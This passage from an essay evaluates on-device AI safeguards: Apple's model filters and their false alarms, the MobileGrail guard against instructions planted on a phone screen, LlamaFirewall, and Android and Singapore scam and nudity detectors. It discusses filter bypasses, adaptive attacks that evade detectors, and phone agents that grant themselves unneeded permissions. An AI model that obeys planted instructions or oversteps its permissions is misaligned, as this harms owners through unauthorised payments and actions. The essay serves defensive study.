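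These reports don't give a false positive rate, since developers whose requests go through have little reason to post. Apple's 2025 overview mentions safety test sets but gives neither recall nor a false positive rate for the filters. Without these figures, developers can't estimate how many false alarms their users would see, though they can for Meta's guard.

Sometimes a false alarm disables another safety feature. The app one sec, which helps people spend less time on social media, uses the model to judge whether a user seems to be in deep distress and should see a crisis support banner. According to its developers' post, *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the filters often block the conversation, so the app never gets the model's judgment. The messages most likely to call for the banner are also the most likely to trigger the filters. The developers could treat the error as a warning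 sign, but the error would also appear for users who had mentioned something harmless.

The permissive setting does not help when the model itself refuses. The thread *Foundation Models* describes a health app that summarises people's own glucose readings and menstrual cycle data. The app had worked since early 2026, but under the second beta of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt, with or without the permissive setting, even though the developer had not changed the code.

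Complaints continued after the public release of iOS 27 and macOS 27. Several posted on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum in September and October 2026 concern the larger Apple model that apps can now use on the company's servers. That model has no permissive setting. One developer asked it to extract names, years and depths from pages about shipwrecks. It refused pages about warships, including one sunk on purpose as an artificial reef, but accepted a page about a ship lost in a cyclone.

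The same developer worked out which filter was responsible by sending the text again with a request to reply only "OK". For the long web pages, this got an answer, so the text had passed the input filter and the output filter must have blocked the extracted facts. For some short notes about naval wrecks, even the request for "OK" failed, so the input filter had blocked the notes themselves. The on-device model with the permissive setting, which is weaker, refused nothing but made up facts about the wrecks.

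### One repair for every app

Apple can fix the filters for all these apps with one change. The question about France worked again in the next beta, and no developer had to do anything. For version 26.4, Apple lists improved guardrails that are less likely to block benign content, and it announced further improvements for version 27.

The same route works for security flaws. Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind a large security conference, got past the model and its filters in 76 of 100 trials, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*. Apple hardened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released in March 2026.

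A comparable flaw in Llama Guard would be much harder to fix everywhere. Meta could publish a better model, but each developer would have to notice it, test it, build it into their app and release an update. Apps that were no longer maintained would never get the fix. Apple's fix reached those apps too, because its filter is part of the operating system.

But apps that rely on the same filter are exposed to the same flaws. RSAC estimated that people owned at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence in December 2025, and that between 100,000 and a million users had installed apps that might be vulnerable. RSAC told Apple about the flaw in October 2025, and the repair took about five months. Developers could not fix Apple's filters themselves during that time. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

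A repair also reaches only the devices whose owners install it. Apple's documentation page *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions of the model, one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to test their prompts on old and new versions so that their apps work for everyone. Someone still on 26.3 has the model and filters from before the repair.

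Apple's central updates can break apps as well as fix them. Apple meant version 26.4 to block harmless content less often, but developers in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* reported that it refused topics that 26.3 had accepted. This could happen if Apple loosened the filters while the new model itself became more cautious. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer reported that, around version 26.5, users began to say a published app had stopped working properly. The developer found that requests that had succeeded a couple of weeks earlier now triggered the filters. Developers who ship their own guard can test a new version before releasing it and keep the old one if the new one does worse.

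Central updating seems to be an advantage for security, because an unfixed flaw in apps that developers no longer maintain is worse than a few weeks of unexpected refusals. It is less clearly better for ordinary quality, because Apple has to set one default for both a children's story app and a crime news reader, and the permissive setting is only a crude way to account for their different needs.

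### Other models on the same machine

False alarms have already led some developers with no bad intentions to switch to a different model, or consider it. One in the thread about version 26.4 had switched to a custom model for the affected parts of an app, but complained that this defeated the purpose of Apple's framework. Another, whose journal entry about a violent crime against a friend had triggered the filters, considered using a downloaded model whenever Apple's returned an error.

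Version 27 makes such a switch much easier. Apple (2026) announced in June that the Foundation Models framework would accept models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which run on those companies' servers. Two other additions run models on the device. Core AI lets developers put their own models into an app, and MLX, Apple's software for running models on its chips, gives access to thousands of open-weight models. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows that a developer can switch by changing only the line of code that names the model.

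Apple's filters don't apply after such a switch, because the setting that controls them belongs to Apple's on-device model, not the session. The framework gives other providers a standard way to report that a model has refused a request, but each provider decides whether its model refuses anything. A company that offers a model through a server can run its own checks there. An open-weight model on the device has only the safeguards from its training and whatever the developer adds, so the developer again has to decide whether to include a classifier such as Llama Guard.

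Apple improved its own on-device models in the same release. The successor to the 3-billion-parameter model is better at logic and tool use, and it accepts images. Apple also introduced a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices, which uses between 1 and 4 billion of those parameters at a time. These improvements give developers a reason to keep using Apple's models, and therefore its filters. They don't give one to a Mac owner who wants answers that the filters block, because that owner can install an open-weight model and use it instead.

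## A guard for a phone agent: blocking instructions planted on the screen

Instructions planted on the screen could make a phone agent pay a stranger, so the phone's owner wants the guard on, unlike a Mac owner who wants the answers that Apple's filters block. Anyone who can send an email, buy an advertisement or post in a group chat can plant this injected content. This adversary controls part of what appears on the screen but does not control the device.

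Apple's filters look for sensitive content, which planted instructions often lack. MobileGrail, a guard with about 2 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, instead compares each action the agent proposes with what the owner asked for. It works without access to the agent's own instructions or reasoning, so in principle it can guard any agent. The guard fails if the agent does something the owner did not authorise.

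### Thirty dollars for Daniel

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the guard with a money transfer. The owner asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel but doesn't give his number. At step 2, the agent looks it up in WhatsApp and finds a number ending in 0173. At step 6, the agent selects a recipient whose number doesn't match. By then, the guard's three-step memory no longer includes the WhatsApp screen, and nothing on the payment screen shows that the recipient is wrong.

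MobileGrail handles this with a written record that it updates at every step. One part lists what the owner authorised, including details the agent looked up and where it found them. Here, that would be Daniel, $30 and the number from WhatsApp. Another part lists instructions that arrived through the screen and actions that conflict with the request, such as choosing the mismatched recipient. The record also shows which operations are complete, so the guard can stop an agent from sending the same report twice or deleting photos before their backup has finished.

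The two lists have to be separate because one message can contain both information the agent needs and instructions it should ignore. In another of the paper's examples, the owner asks the agent to read an email about a new colleague and check that her pending invitation to a shared workspace has the right address and role. The email contains both details, along with an instruction to revoke the invitation. If the guard kept a single summary, it could lose track of where that instruction came from and later treat it as part of the owner's request.

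Vague permission doesn't count as authorisation either. If the owner says "do what Ella tells you" and Ella's message asks for money, the guard should still block the transfer. It should allow the transfer if the owner names Ella and sets a limit on the amount.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the record contributes using 35 pairs of steps in which the agent performs the same action, once against the owner's wishes and once with permission. With the full record, a version of the guard judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs and got at least one step wrong in the other 13. Without the record of authorisation, it judged both correctly in 7 pairs. With an ordinary summary in place of the two lists, it did so in 18, so most of the benefit on these pairs comes from remembering the request at all.

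### Two labels and a window

The guard makes two decisions about each proposed action. It labels the action "unsafe" if the action would itself carry out the violation. It chooses "block" if there are already good grounds to stop the agent, which may be several steps before the unsafe action. The guard always blocks an action it labels unsafe.

| Step | What the agent proposes | Correct safety label | Blocking |
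|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look up Daniel's number | Safe | Not justified |
| 6 | Select the wrong recipient | Safe | Justified |
| 7 | Enter the amount | Safe | Justified |
| 8 | Tap "Send", which opens a confirmation box | Safe, but "unsafe" is tolerated | Justified |
| 9 | Tap "Confirm", which moves the money | Unsafe | Required |

The paper calls steps 6 to 9 the intervention window. It starts at the first action that no legitimate reading of the request explains and ends at the action that does the damage. Opening a banking app or coming across a suspicious message is not enough to start it.

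Training doesn't penalise the guard for calling a step like step 8 unsafe, because nobody can tell from a "Send" button whether it sends the money or asks for confirmation first. Even within Dropbox, tapping "Delete link" brings up a confirmation box, whereas tapping "Share" shares the file immediately.

Earlier guards for phone agents had only the "unsafe" label, so the only way to make them intervene sooner was to apply that label to earlier steps. Opening an app could then count as unsafe because of what happened later, and a guard trained on such labels would also reject harmless tasks that began by opening the same app. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OS-Sentinel, a guard of this type running on the large model Kimi-K2.6, caught 39.3% of the violations and interrupted 57.1% of the harmless tasks. With MobileGrail's detailed policy instead, the same model caught 87.2% and interrupted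 8.1%. This comparison favours MobileGrail's approach because the test uses its definition of a violation.

### Making a miss cost more than a false alarm

To train the guard, Zhang and colleagues built a test phone with 32 apps, most of them imitations of services such as banking, messaging and shopping. The apps log every change, so the researchers could identify the exact tap that moved the money. They first trained the guard on about 21,600 steps to imitate the judgments of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model. They then adjusted its timing with reinforcement learning, which scores the guard's own decisions.

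The guard earns 2 points for blocking the step that completes a violation and loses 2 for allowing it. Outside the window, it earns 1 point for allowing an action and loses 1 for blocking it. Within the window but before the final step, it gets 0 points either way, so it can block early or wait without penalty. The penalty for missing the final step is therefore twice the penalty for blocking before the window.

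This ratio determines how sure the guard has to be. Suppose a step has probability p of completing a violation and is otherwise innocent. The average rewards are:

blocking: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

allowing: −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p

Blocking is the better choice whenever p is above one third. If both errors cost the same, the threshold would be one half.

A correct safety label adds another point and a wrong one subtracts one, so the guard should label an action unsafe only when the chance of a violation is above one half. If the chance is 40%, the guard maximizes its expected reward by blocking the action but labelling it safe. The training also multiplies the rewards by 1.5 when the guard judges the matching step of a harmless task. When the guard is deciding between a violation and its harmless counterpart, this raises the threshold for blocking to three sevenths, or about 43%, which discourages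 it from blocking every payment.

### Tests on recorded runs

The main test, MobileVeto, contains 210 unsafe action sequences, each paired with a harmless one. The harmless sequence usually performs the same operation with the owner's permission. If no permission could make the operation acceptable, as with an abusive message, the harmless sequence has acceptable content instead. A guard that treated every payment as unsafe would therefore do badly on the harmless sequences.

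Some sequences contain more than one violation, so there are 290 in total.

| Guard | Violations intercepted | Violations allowed | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same small model before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |

Training reduced the guard's false alarms much more than it improved recall. The untrained model interrupted three quarters of the harmless tasks, so it probably caught many of the violations just by blocking so much. MobileGrail did about equally well on apps in its training data (76.7%) and apps outside it (76.0%). This is encouraging, although the same research team built both sets.

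The drawback of keeping the guard on the phone is that MobileGrail allowed about six times as many violations as Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also interrupted about one harmless task in six. That rate would probably be lower in everyday use, where few tasks resemble a violation as closely as the twins do.

The compressed version had a median delay of 4.7 seconds on a phone and used 3.67 GiB of memory. It intercepted 71.4% of violations and interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks. It gives shorter reasons and was not trained with reinforcement learning. The paper gives no phone timings for the version that scored 76.2%. At 4.7 seconds per action, a task with 20 actions would take about a minute and a half longer, which some owners would find too slow for ordering a coffee, even if they want protection from strangers.

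### Tests with a working agent

Zhang and colleagues also tested MobileGrail as a guard for a working agent, based on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B, on the 110 tasks of the public test GhostEI-Bench. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, which is unusual for a safety measure. The guard gives the agent the reason for blocking an action, and the agent can then return to the owner's task instead of following the planted instruction.

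Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the guard cuts short still counts as partly successful. Among tasks that the agent didn't fail for ordinary reasons, the share in which an attack fully or partly succeeded fell from 34.2% to 26.6%. The drop in fully successful attacks, from 13 to 3, is a better measure of harm to the owner, but it comes from a small number of cases.

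Switching to a better agent helped at least as much as adding a guard. With no guard, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna completed 67 tasks, while 2 attacks on it succeeded fully and 7 succeeded partially. A phone maker with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on a better agent first. The paper doesn't report results for the stronger agent with the guard.

### Meta's LlamaFirewall

In April 2025, Meta released an earlier set of defences against injected content. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that developers can use together. PromptGuard 2 scans incoming text, such as a web page, for the explicit phrasing that attackers often use to override a model's instructions. Its two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, and either would fit on a phone. AlignmentCheck checks whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's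 goal. It needs a large model, and Meta's main test used Llama 4 Maverick, which is far too big for a phone.

The first PromptGuard had a broader task that included detecting attempts to redirect an agent towards a new goal. Meta narrowed the task because the classifier raised too many false alarms without information about what the user wanted. A sentence such as "forward this to the accounts team" might be an attack or an ordinary part of the job, depending on the user's request. MobileGrail gets this context from its record of authorisation, but its model is more than 20 times the size of the larger PromptGuard 2 model.

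Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both classifiers on recorded runs of ten language models doing the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public test for agents.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

LlamaFirewall reduced the number of completed tasks while MobileGrail increased it, but the difference may be due to how the researchers ran the tests. LlamaFirewall was tested on recorded runs, which couldn't change after a warning, so every false alarm on a successful run counted as a failed task. MobileGrail's agent could correct itself and continue. The recordings also contained only one type of attack, and a run counted as defended if either classifier flagged it at any point, so the scores don't show whether the warning came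 in time. LlamaFirewall also works only on text, a serious limitation for agents that work from screenshots.

### Attackers who try again

MobileGrail intercepted 76.2% of violations. In a few of the remaining cases, the guard blocked the action but labelled it safe, so it let through 20.3% of violations. It therefore stops about four in five violations caused by an agent's own mistakes, but an attacker who can retry will look for the ones it misses.

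Suppose that the agent always obeys the planted instruction and that each attempt independently has a 20.3% chance of getting past the guard. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

1 − 0.797ⁿ

This comes to about 49% after three attempts and 90% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks will fail every time and others will work every time. The attacker only needs to find one that works and can then send it to every phone with the same guard.

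Running the guard on the device makes this search easier, since an attacker can practise on a copy in private. Zhang and colleagues plan to publish the trained model anyway. The operator of a cloud service might notice thousands of similar failed attempts and respond. If a guard never sends screens off the phone, its maker would have no such warning unless they collected reports some other way.

Zhang and colleagues did not test MobileGrail against attackers who adapt to it. Their attack generator learned from its failures against the agent rather than the guard. Tests of detectors often have the same gap. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which covers detectors including PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by adding a test in which the attacker revises an injection after each failure.

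Defences do much worse when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past most of 12 published defences, including Meta's PromptGuard, with success rates above 90%. They concluded that detectors are still a useful but limited layer against unsophisticated attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But that check had to keep secrets out of the model's replies, which is easier for ordinary code than recognising a wrong recipient.

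According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that scores 10% higher on a fixed test is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The defences that last tend to use information that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. This is an argument for MobileGrail's separate lists, which record that information. But the guard writes those lists after reading the same screen as the agent, so planted text could also mislead the guard.

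Anthropic has published figures on how retrying affects attacks on its own models. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain well before the 200th, so some targets evidently resisted every attempt.

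Models have since become much harder to redirect. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against the best model from any other company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, according to The Decoder. These tests differ from the one for Opus 4.6, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest that a guard's misses will matter less as agents improve, because an attack has to get past both. Repeated attempts still help attackers, whose success rate against Opus 5 was ten times higher within 15 attempts than on one.

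### Limiting what the agent may do

Limiting an agent's permissions works even if no classifier recognises the attack. An agent without access to the banking app can't use that app to pay anyone, however persuasive the planted text is. Security engineers call this principle least privilege: a program gets only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes it as a necessary part of any defence against injected content, to be combined with methods that separate instructions from data.

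Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple test for developers. Under this rule, an agent should do no more than two of three things in one session unless a person supervises it: read untrusted content, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. For example, an email assistant that reads spam and has access to the whole inbox should send nothing to strangers until the owner approves the draft.

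A phone agent often does all three, since it reads messages from strangers, works in apps where the owner is already signed in, and taps buttons that send or buy things. Under Meta's rule, the agent would need a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to reduce the worst damage while detection of injected content remains unreliable, and says it doesn't replace other precautions.

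Google already uses such limits on some Pixel and Samsung phones, where its Gemini assistant can order food or book a ride by operating other apps. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says the assistant is designed to use only the apps and actions relevant to the task. It may hand control back to the owner to enter a password or complete a payment, and it aims to ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address. The owner can turn the feature off or make it ask permission every time. Google says these safeguards do not guarantee protection and that the owner is responsible for what the assistant does.

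Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that it is building further safeguards into Android against injected content, similar to those in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Unlike MobileGrail, this model receives only a description of the action and none of the untrusted page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. This also gives it less information. In the example of Daniel's transfer, a checker without access to the WhatsApp chat might not be able to determine which number was his.

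Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can read or act on during a task, and asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites. A classifier for injected content runs alongside these limits. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything, and presents it as one layer among several.

Permission limits have weaknesses too. An agent shouldn't set its own, because it may grant itself access to finish the job. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes phone agents that approve unnecessary permission requests in pop-up windows, with no attacker involved. If the owner makes every decision instead, they get too many requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends permissions like those of phone apps, but warns that they bring the same prompt fatigue and that people tend to grant too much.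 A guard adds to this fatigue if it interrupts harmless tasks to ask the owner for a decision.

Precise rules for taps on a screen are also difficult to write. A developer can restrict the amount and recipient for a software tool called "send payment", but a tap at a certain point on the screen could mean almost anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that agents operating phones and browsers don't fit well with the more precise forms of access control. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that, as of June 2026, nobody knew whether rule-based limits on an agent's actions would hold against a strong attacker who knew the rules.

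A guard and a set of permissions cover different parts of the problem. Permissions can keep an agent that is ordering groceries out of the owner's bank account and photos. They can't help much with Daniel's $30, because that task requires access to payments. A confirmation screen would help only if the owner noticed that the number was wrong, and few people know their friends' numbers by heart. MobileGrail has the right number in its record and can compare the two for them.

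### When the request itself is the problem

MobileGrail judges actions mainly by what the user authorised, so it gives little protection against the user. The one restriction in its policy is that the user cannot authorise harm to others, so sending a harassing message is unsafe even if the user dictates the words and names the recipient. The published scores combine such cases with planted instructions, so they don't show how often the guard enforces this restriction.

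The guard also cannot identify who is making the request. If an abusive partner picks up the unlocked phone and tells the agent to share the owner's location, the guard treats the request as authorised by the user. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a guard for phone agents that screens the request itself before the agent begins. Its examples of requests to reject include resetting the phone to its factory settings and forwarding all verification codes to another number. This could stop a thief or a partner from using the agent that way, but it would also stop owners from asking the agent to reset their own phones.

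An owner set on misuse can remove either guard, and doesn't need an agent to type a harassing message.

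## Warnings about nude images and scams sent by strangers: Android's on-device detectors

The recipient's phone can also check for harassing messages as they arrive. Google has built two detectors that do this for Android. One blurs pictures that may contain nudity, and the other warns about likely scams. The adversary in both cases is the sender, who chooses the words and pictures but can't access the recipient's phone. The first detector fails if a nude picture appears unblurred, and the second fails if the recipient pays a scammer without having seen a warning.

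An owner who switches off one of these detectors mainly gives up their own protection. Other people may lose a little too, since one person's scam report can help Google stop the same sender elsewhere. But switching the detector off doesn't give the owner any new way to harm anyone.

### Blurred pictures in Google Messages

Google (2024) announced Sensitive Content Warnings, an optional Google Messages feature that blurs pictures that may contain nudity. The recipient can then read advice, block the sender's number or view the picture. The feature also asks for confirmation before the user sends or forwards a nude picture, partly to prevent accidents.

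SafetyCore, a separate Android service that any app can call, does the classifying. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it runs on phones with Android 9 or later, classifies content only when an app requests it, and sends neither the content nor the result to Google. Google Messages uses it to check pictures and videos only while the warnings are on.

According to Google's help page, sensitive content warnings are off by default for adults and on for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Teenagers can turn them off unless a parent supervises the account. In a supervised account, only the parent can do this, and the child gets a notification when the setting changes, according to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*. Adults can turn the warnings on under "Protection & safety" in the Google Messages settings.

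Google publishes neither recall nor a false positive rate for the warnings. It says only that the feature "isn't perfect" and that it can miss nude images or flag harmless ones. SafetyCore had more than a billion downloads by February 2025, but that figure includes phones where the warnings are off. Probably far fewer adults have them on, because they are off by default for adults and many people never change a default. Most unwanted pictures sent to adults may therefore reach phones where the detector isn't running, although few of the recipients would have objected to it. Google could turn the warnings on for everyone, but adults who exchange nude pictures by choice would then have to get past a blur each time.

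### An app that arrived without notice

Google introduced SafetyCore in October 2024, but the warnings it supports began to reach users only in April 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages is rolling out its new warning for explicit images* (2025). In the meantime, people found an unfamiliar app on their phones. In the Android Central forum post *Google is secretly installing more spyware on your phones*, Mooncatt complained that Google had installed it without users' knowledge or consent. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Android System SafetyCore* lists the installation as a consumer protection incident dated 22 January 2025 and says that owners can uninstall the app but may have trouble finding it.

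Some complaints were wrong about what the app did. One widely shared post claimed that SafetyCore could scan the owner's photo gallery and took up 2 GB. MSPoweruser's *Google explains why SafetyCore is "secretly" installed on your Android phones* reports that after Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, reposted the claim, Google publicly replied that SafetyCore was a system service that ran entirely on the device. By then the app had an average rating of 2.2 stars from more than 50,000 reviews. Google recommends keeping the app, but some owners removed it, although nobody has published a count.

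Google's reply dealt with privacy, but many of the complaints were about consent. Adults could choose whether SafetyCore classified their pictures, because the warnings are off by default, but they had no choice about its installation. An idle classifier does no harm, but owners who saw its name in a list of installed apps could not tell that it was idle or would stay idle. Those who removed it also lost a protection that Google had not yet explained to them.

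Google now publishes transparency logs for SafetyCore. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* reports that Google is also introducing a public ledger of the apps it has signed, starting on Pixel phones with Android 17. Entries in a ledger like this are permanent, so owners can check that their software is an official version, but the ledger doesn't show them what the software does.

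WhatsApp's scam detector, Scam Alert, comes with stronger evidence of what it does. Meta (2026) described it in August, at the start of a limited test. The phone downloads the classifier only after the user turns the feature on. Meta publishes the model's weights so that outside researchers can confirm it screens only for scams, and users can keep a log of the messages it flags. This seems a better way to introduce a classifier than Google's, although far fewer people will have one on their phones.

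### Scam warnings for messages and calls

Many scams begin with harmless small talk, so a detector that checks only the first message will miss them. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes Scam Detection as a way to spot suspicious patterns later in the conversation. A version for phone calls checks for speech patterns common in fraud and alerts the owner during the call.

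The table compares these two with WhatsApp's Scam Alert and AntiScam Pango, an app that Singapore's government released for testing in November 2026.

| Detector | Default for adults | What leaves the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Google Messages | On | Links, the numbers of senders who aren't contacts, and sometimes the text of unencrypted messages |
| Google's Phone app | Off | Nothing |
| WhatsApp Scam Alert | Off | Anonymous counts of warnings and of users' responses; messages only if the user shares them |
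| AntiScam Pango | Users install it themselves | Messages that the user reports; statistics on scam patterns if the user agrees |

In Google Messages, Scam Detection is part of spam protection, which Google turns on automatically and then tells the user about. The owner can turn it off under "Spam protection" in the app's settings. The detector for calls is off by default, probably because people object more to software that listens to them. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the call detector beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes afterwards so that the other person knows it is on. Owners can turn it off for a single call from the call screen or for all calls in the Phone app's settings. Neither help page gives a separate default for children.

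When Google launched the feature, it told The Stack that it used only messages flagged by users to refine its models. According to its help page on spam protection, Google may also train its models on signals from unencrypted messages. This mainly concerns ordinary text messages, because chats between Google Messages users over RCS, the successor to SMS, are end-to-end encrypted.

Google has published large numbers for the reach of its defences but no error rates. *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that these defences together block or warn about more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, a total that includes false alarms as well as real scams. A forum summary, *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, describes a survey from October 2025 in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report having received no scam texts.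 This measure is closer to what owners care about, but it can't separate the effect of the on-device classifier from the effects of Google's other filters or of differences between the people who buy each kind of phone.

### Singapore's AntiScam Pango

People in Singapore lost S$913.1 million to scams in 2025. On 14 October 2026, Google DeepMind and the country's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) announced a detector designed for local scams. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) presents it as a way to catch scams in private chats without sending any data to the cloud.

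The detector works in two steps, according to Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs*. A light, low-power program screens incoming messages. If it finds something suspicious, a specialised version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, checks a longer stretch of the conversation for manipulation, such as impersonation or an unusual request. The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users* reports that the developers trained the model on anonymised scam reports and tested it on invented conversations in local speech.

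GovTech released the app three weeks later. The Straits Times' *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (2026) describes how the app checks WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS messages and explains which signs made a conversation look suspicious. The app never blocks or deletes a message. It is available only on Android, which lets an app request access to other apps' notifications.

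On the app's help site, PANGO explains that this access covers only the preview text of new notifications, and that the app can't open a chat or see what the user wrote. It may miss a message if the user has muted the chat or is already reading it, according to PANGO's *Are there messages the app might miss?*. This makes it harder to catch the slow scams that the model is meant to detect. In Clubic's example, a fake recruiter chats with someone for days before asking for a fee. The victim may well have the chat open when the request arrives, in which case no notification appears for the app to read.

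Owners can withdraw the app's permissions in the phone's settings, or exclude any of the three messaging services. PANGO calls the app experimental and recommends the government's older app, ScamShield, to most people.

The only accuracy figure in circulation is 89%, from Post Today's *สิงค์โปร์จับมือ Google พัฒนาโมเดล AI ตรวจจับสแกมเมอร์ผ่านข้อความ* (2026), a Thai news report that doesn't explain how the figure was measured. Accuracy alone means little when scams are rare, because a detector that never warned about anything would nearly always be right. If "89%" meant the app judged 89% of harmless messages correctly, someone who received 300 of them a week would get 33 false warnings and would soon delete the app. The figure probably comes from a test set with a much larger share of scams, in which case it doesn't show how many false warnings to expect on a real phone.

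### The same model on every phone

Someone who sends scams or nude images can practise on a private copy of the detector, just as an attacker who plants instructions for a phone agent can practise on a copy of the classifier that guards it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) showed that a person with a copy of SafetyCore's model can prepare images that get past it.

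Average recall is misleading when a scammer sends the same message to many phones, because phones with the same model all classify it the same way. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the different scam messages in a test, and a scammer sends one message to 10,000 phones. If the phones made independent mistakes, about 9,000 owners would get a warning, and some of them would report the sender, which would help protect the rest. With a shared model, either all 10,000 owners get a warning or none do, and a scammer who tests the message beforehand can make sure none do. Without warnings, people also have less reason to report the sender.

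The maker of a detector may not notice when scammers find a way past it. Meta collects anonymous counts of how often Scam Alert shows a warning and how people respond, and can use them to estimate how many warnings are false. A missed scam produces no warning, so the counts don't include it. A sudden drop in warnings could mean that scammers were evading the model or that they were sending fewer scams.

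### Scammers need only a few victims

A person who sends an unwanted nude picture usually has one recipient in mind, so they can't make up for a detected picture by sending it to thousands of other people. With 90% recall, a recipient who would have seen ten such pictures sees about one, which is a real improvement. Most such senders have little reason to study the classifier first, though someone obsessed with a particular victim might.

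Scammers can make up for a low success rate by sending more messages. CNA's *She led ScamShield's AI upgrade to help Singaporeans fight scams* describes a December 2021 campaign in which fake text messages appeared to come from the bank OCBC. The 790 victims lost S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,300 each, and one lost S$500,000. The bank later repaid the victims.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a detector has to be. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 would fall for the scam if no warning appeared, and that nobody who sees a warning pays. The scammer's average income per message is then:

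income per message = share that gets past the detector × 1/10,000 × S$17,300

Without a detector, this comes to S$1.73. A detector with 90% recall reduces it to about 17 cents, and one with 99% recall to less than 2 cents. If each message cost the scammer 5 cents to send, the campaign would still be profitable against the first detector but not against the second. High recall is therefore much more valuable against scams than against unwanted pictures, where each additional percentage point prevents about the same amount of harm. Scammers also gain a lot from testing a message in advance, because one that gets past the detector on every phone earns the full S$1.73 again.

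Scams are easier to stop than nude images in one respect, because the detector gets more than one chance. A nude image does its harm as soon as the recipient sees it, whereas a scammer who builds trust over several days has to send many messages, any of which could trigger a warning. Long conversations also take the scammer more effort than bulk texts, and a late warning wastes all of that effort.

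### Updates and different models

Frequent updates are the simplest remedy. WhatsApp downloads its classifier separately from the app, so Meta can improve it without waiting for people to install a new version. Apple can similarly repair its filters centrally. An update can catch messages that passed the old model and are still circulating. But scammers receive the update too, and can test new messages against it the same day. Updates therefore work best against people who reuse old material and only delay those who keep testing.

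Another remedy is to give phones different models, so that a message prepared to evade one may be caught by another. Google already does this to some extent with its call detector, which uses the Gemini Nano model on the Pixel 9 and later phones and other models on older ones. If four equally common models had unrelated weaknesses, a message that passed only one of them would go unflagged on a quarter of phones. That would be a useful reduction, but a scammer who needs only a few victims may find enough on those phones, or can test the message on all four models. When the model depends on the phone's age, people who can't afford a new phone also tend to be left with the weaker model.

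Giving phones different models also makes a classifier harder to trust. Meta promises that nobody can send a special model to a particular user, because such a model could search that person's messages for something other than scams. It therefore records every version in a public ledger before any phone receives it. It tests several versions at once, but each phone picks its group at random and Meta sets a minimum group size. Scammers can obtain every published version. A secret model for each phone would be harder for them to prepare for, but owners could not check what it detected.

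Publishing the weights helps scammers as much as it helps researchers. Meta seems to have accepted this, and it plans to extend its rewards for security researchers to cover systematic ways to evade the model. Publishing may add little risk, since the work on SafetyCore suggests that keeping a model's details private doesn't protect it for long once it is on people's phones.

### Checks on the sender

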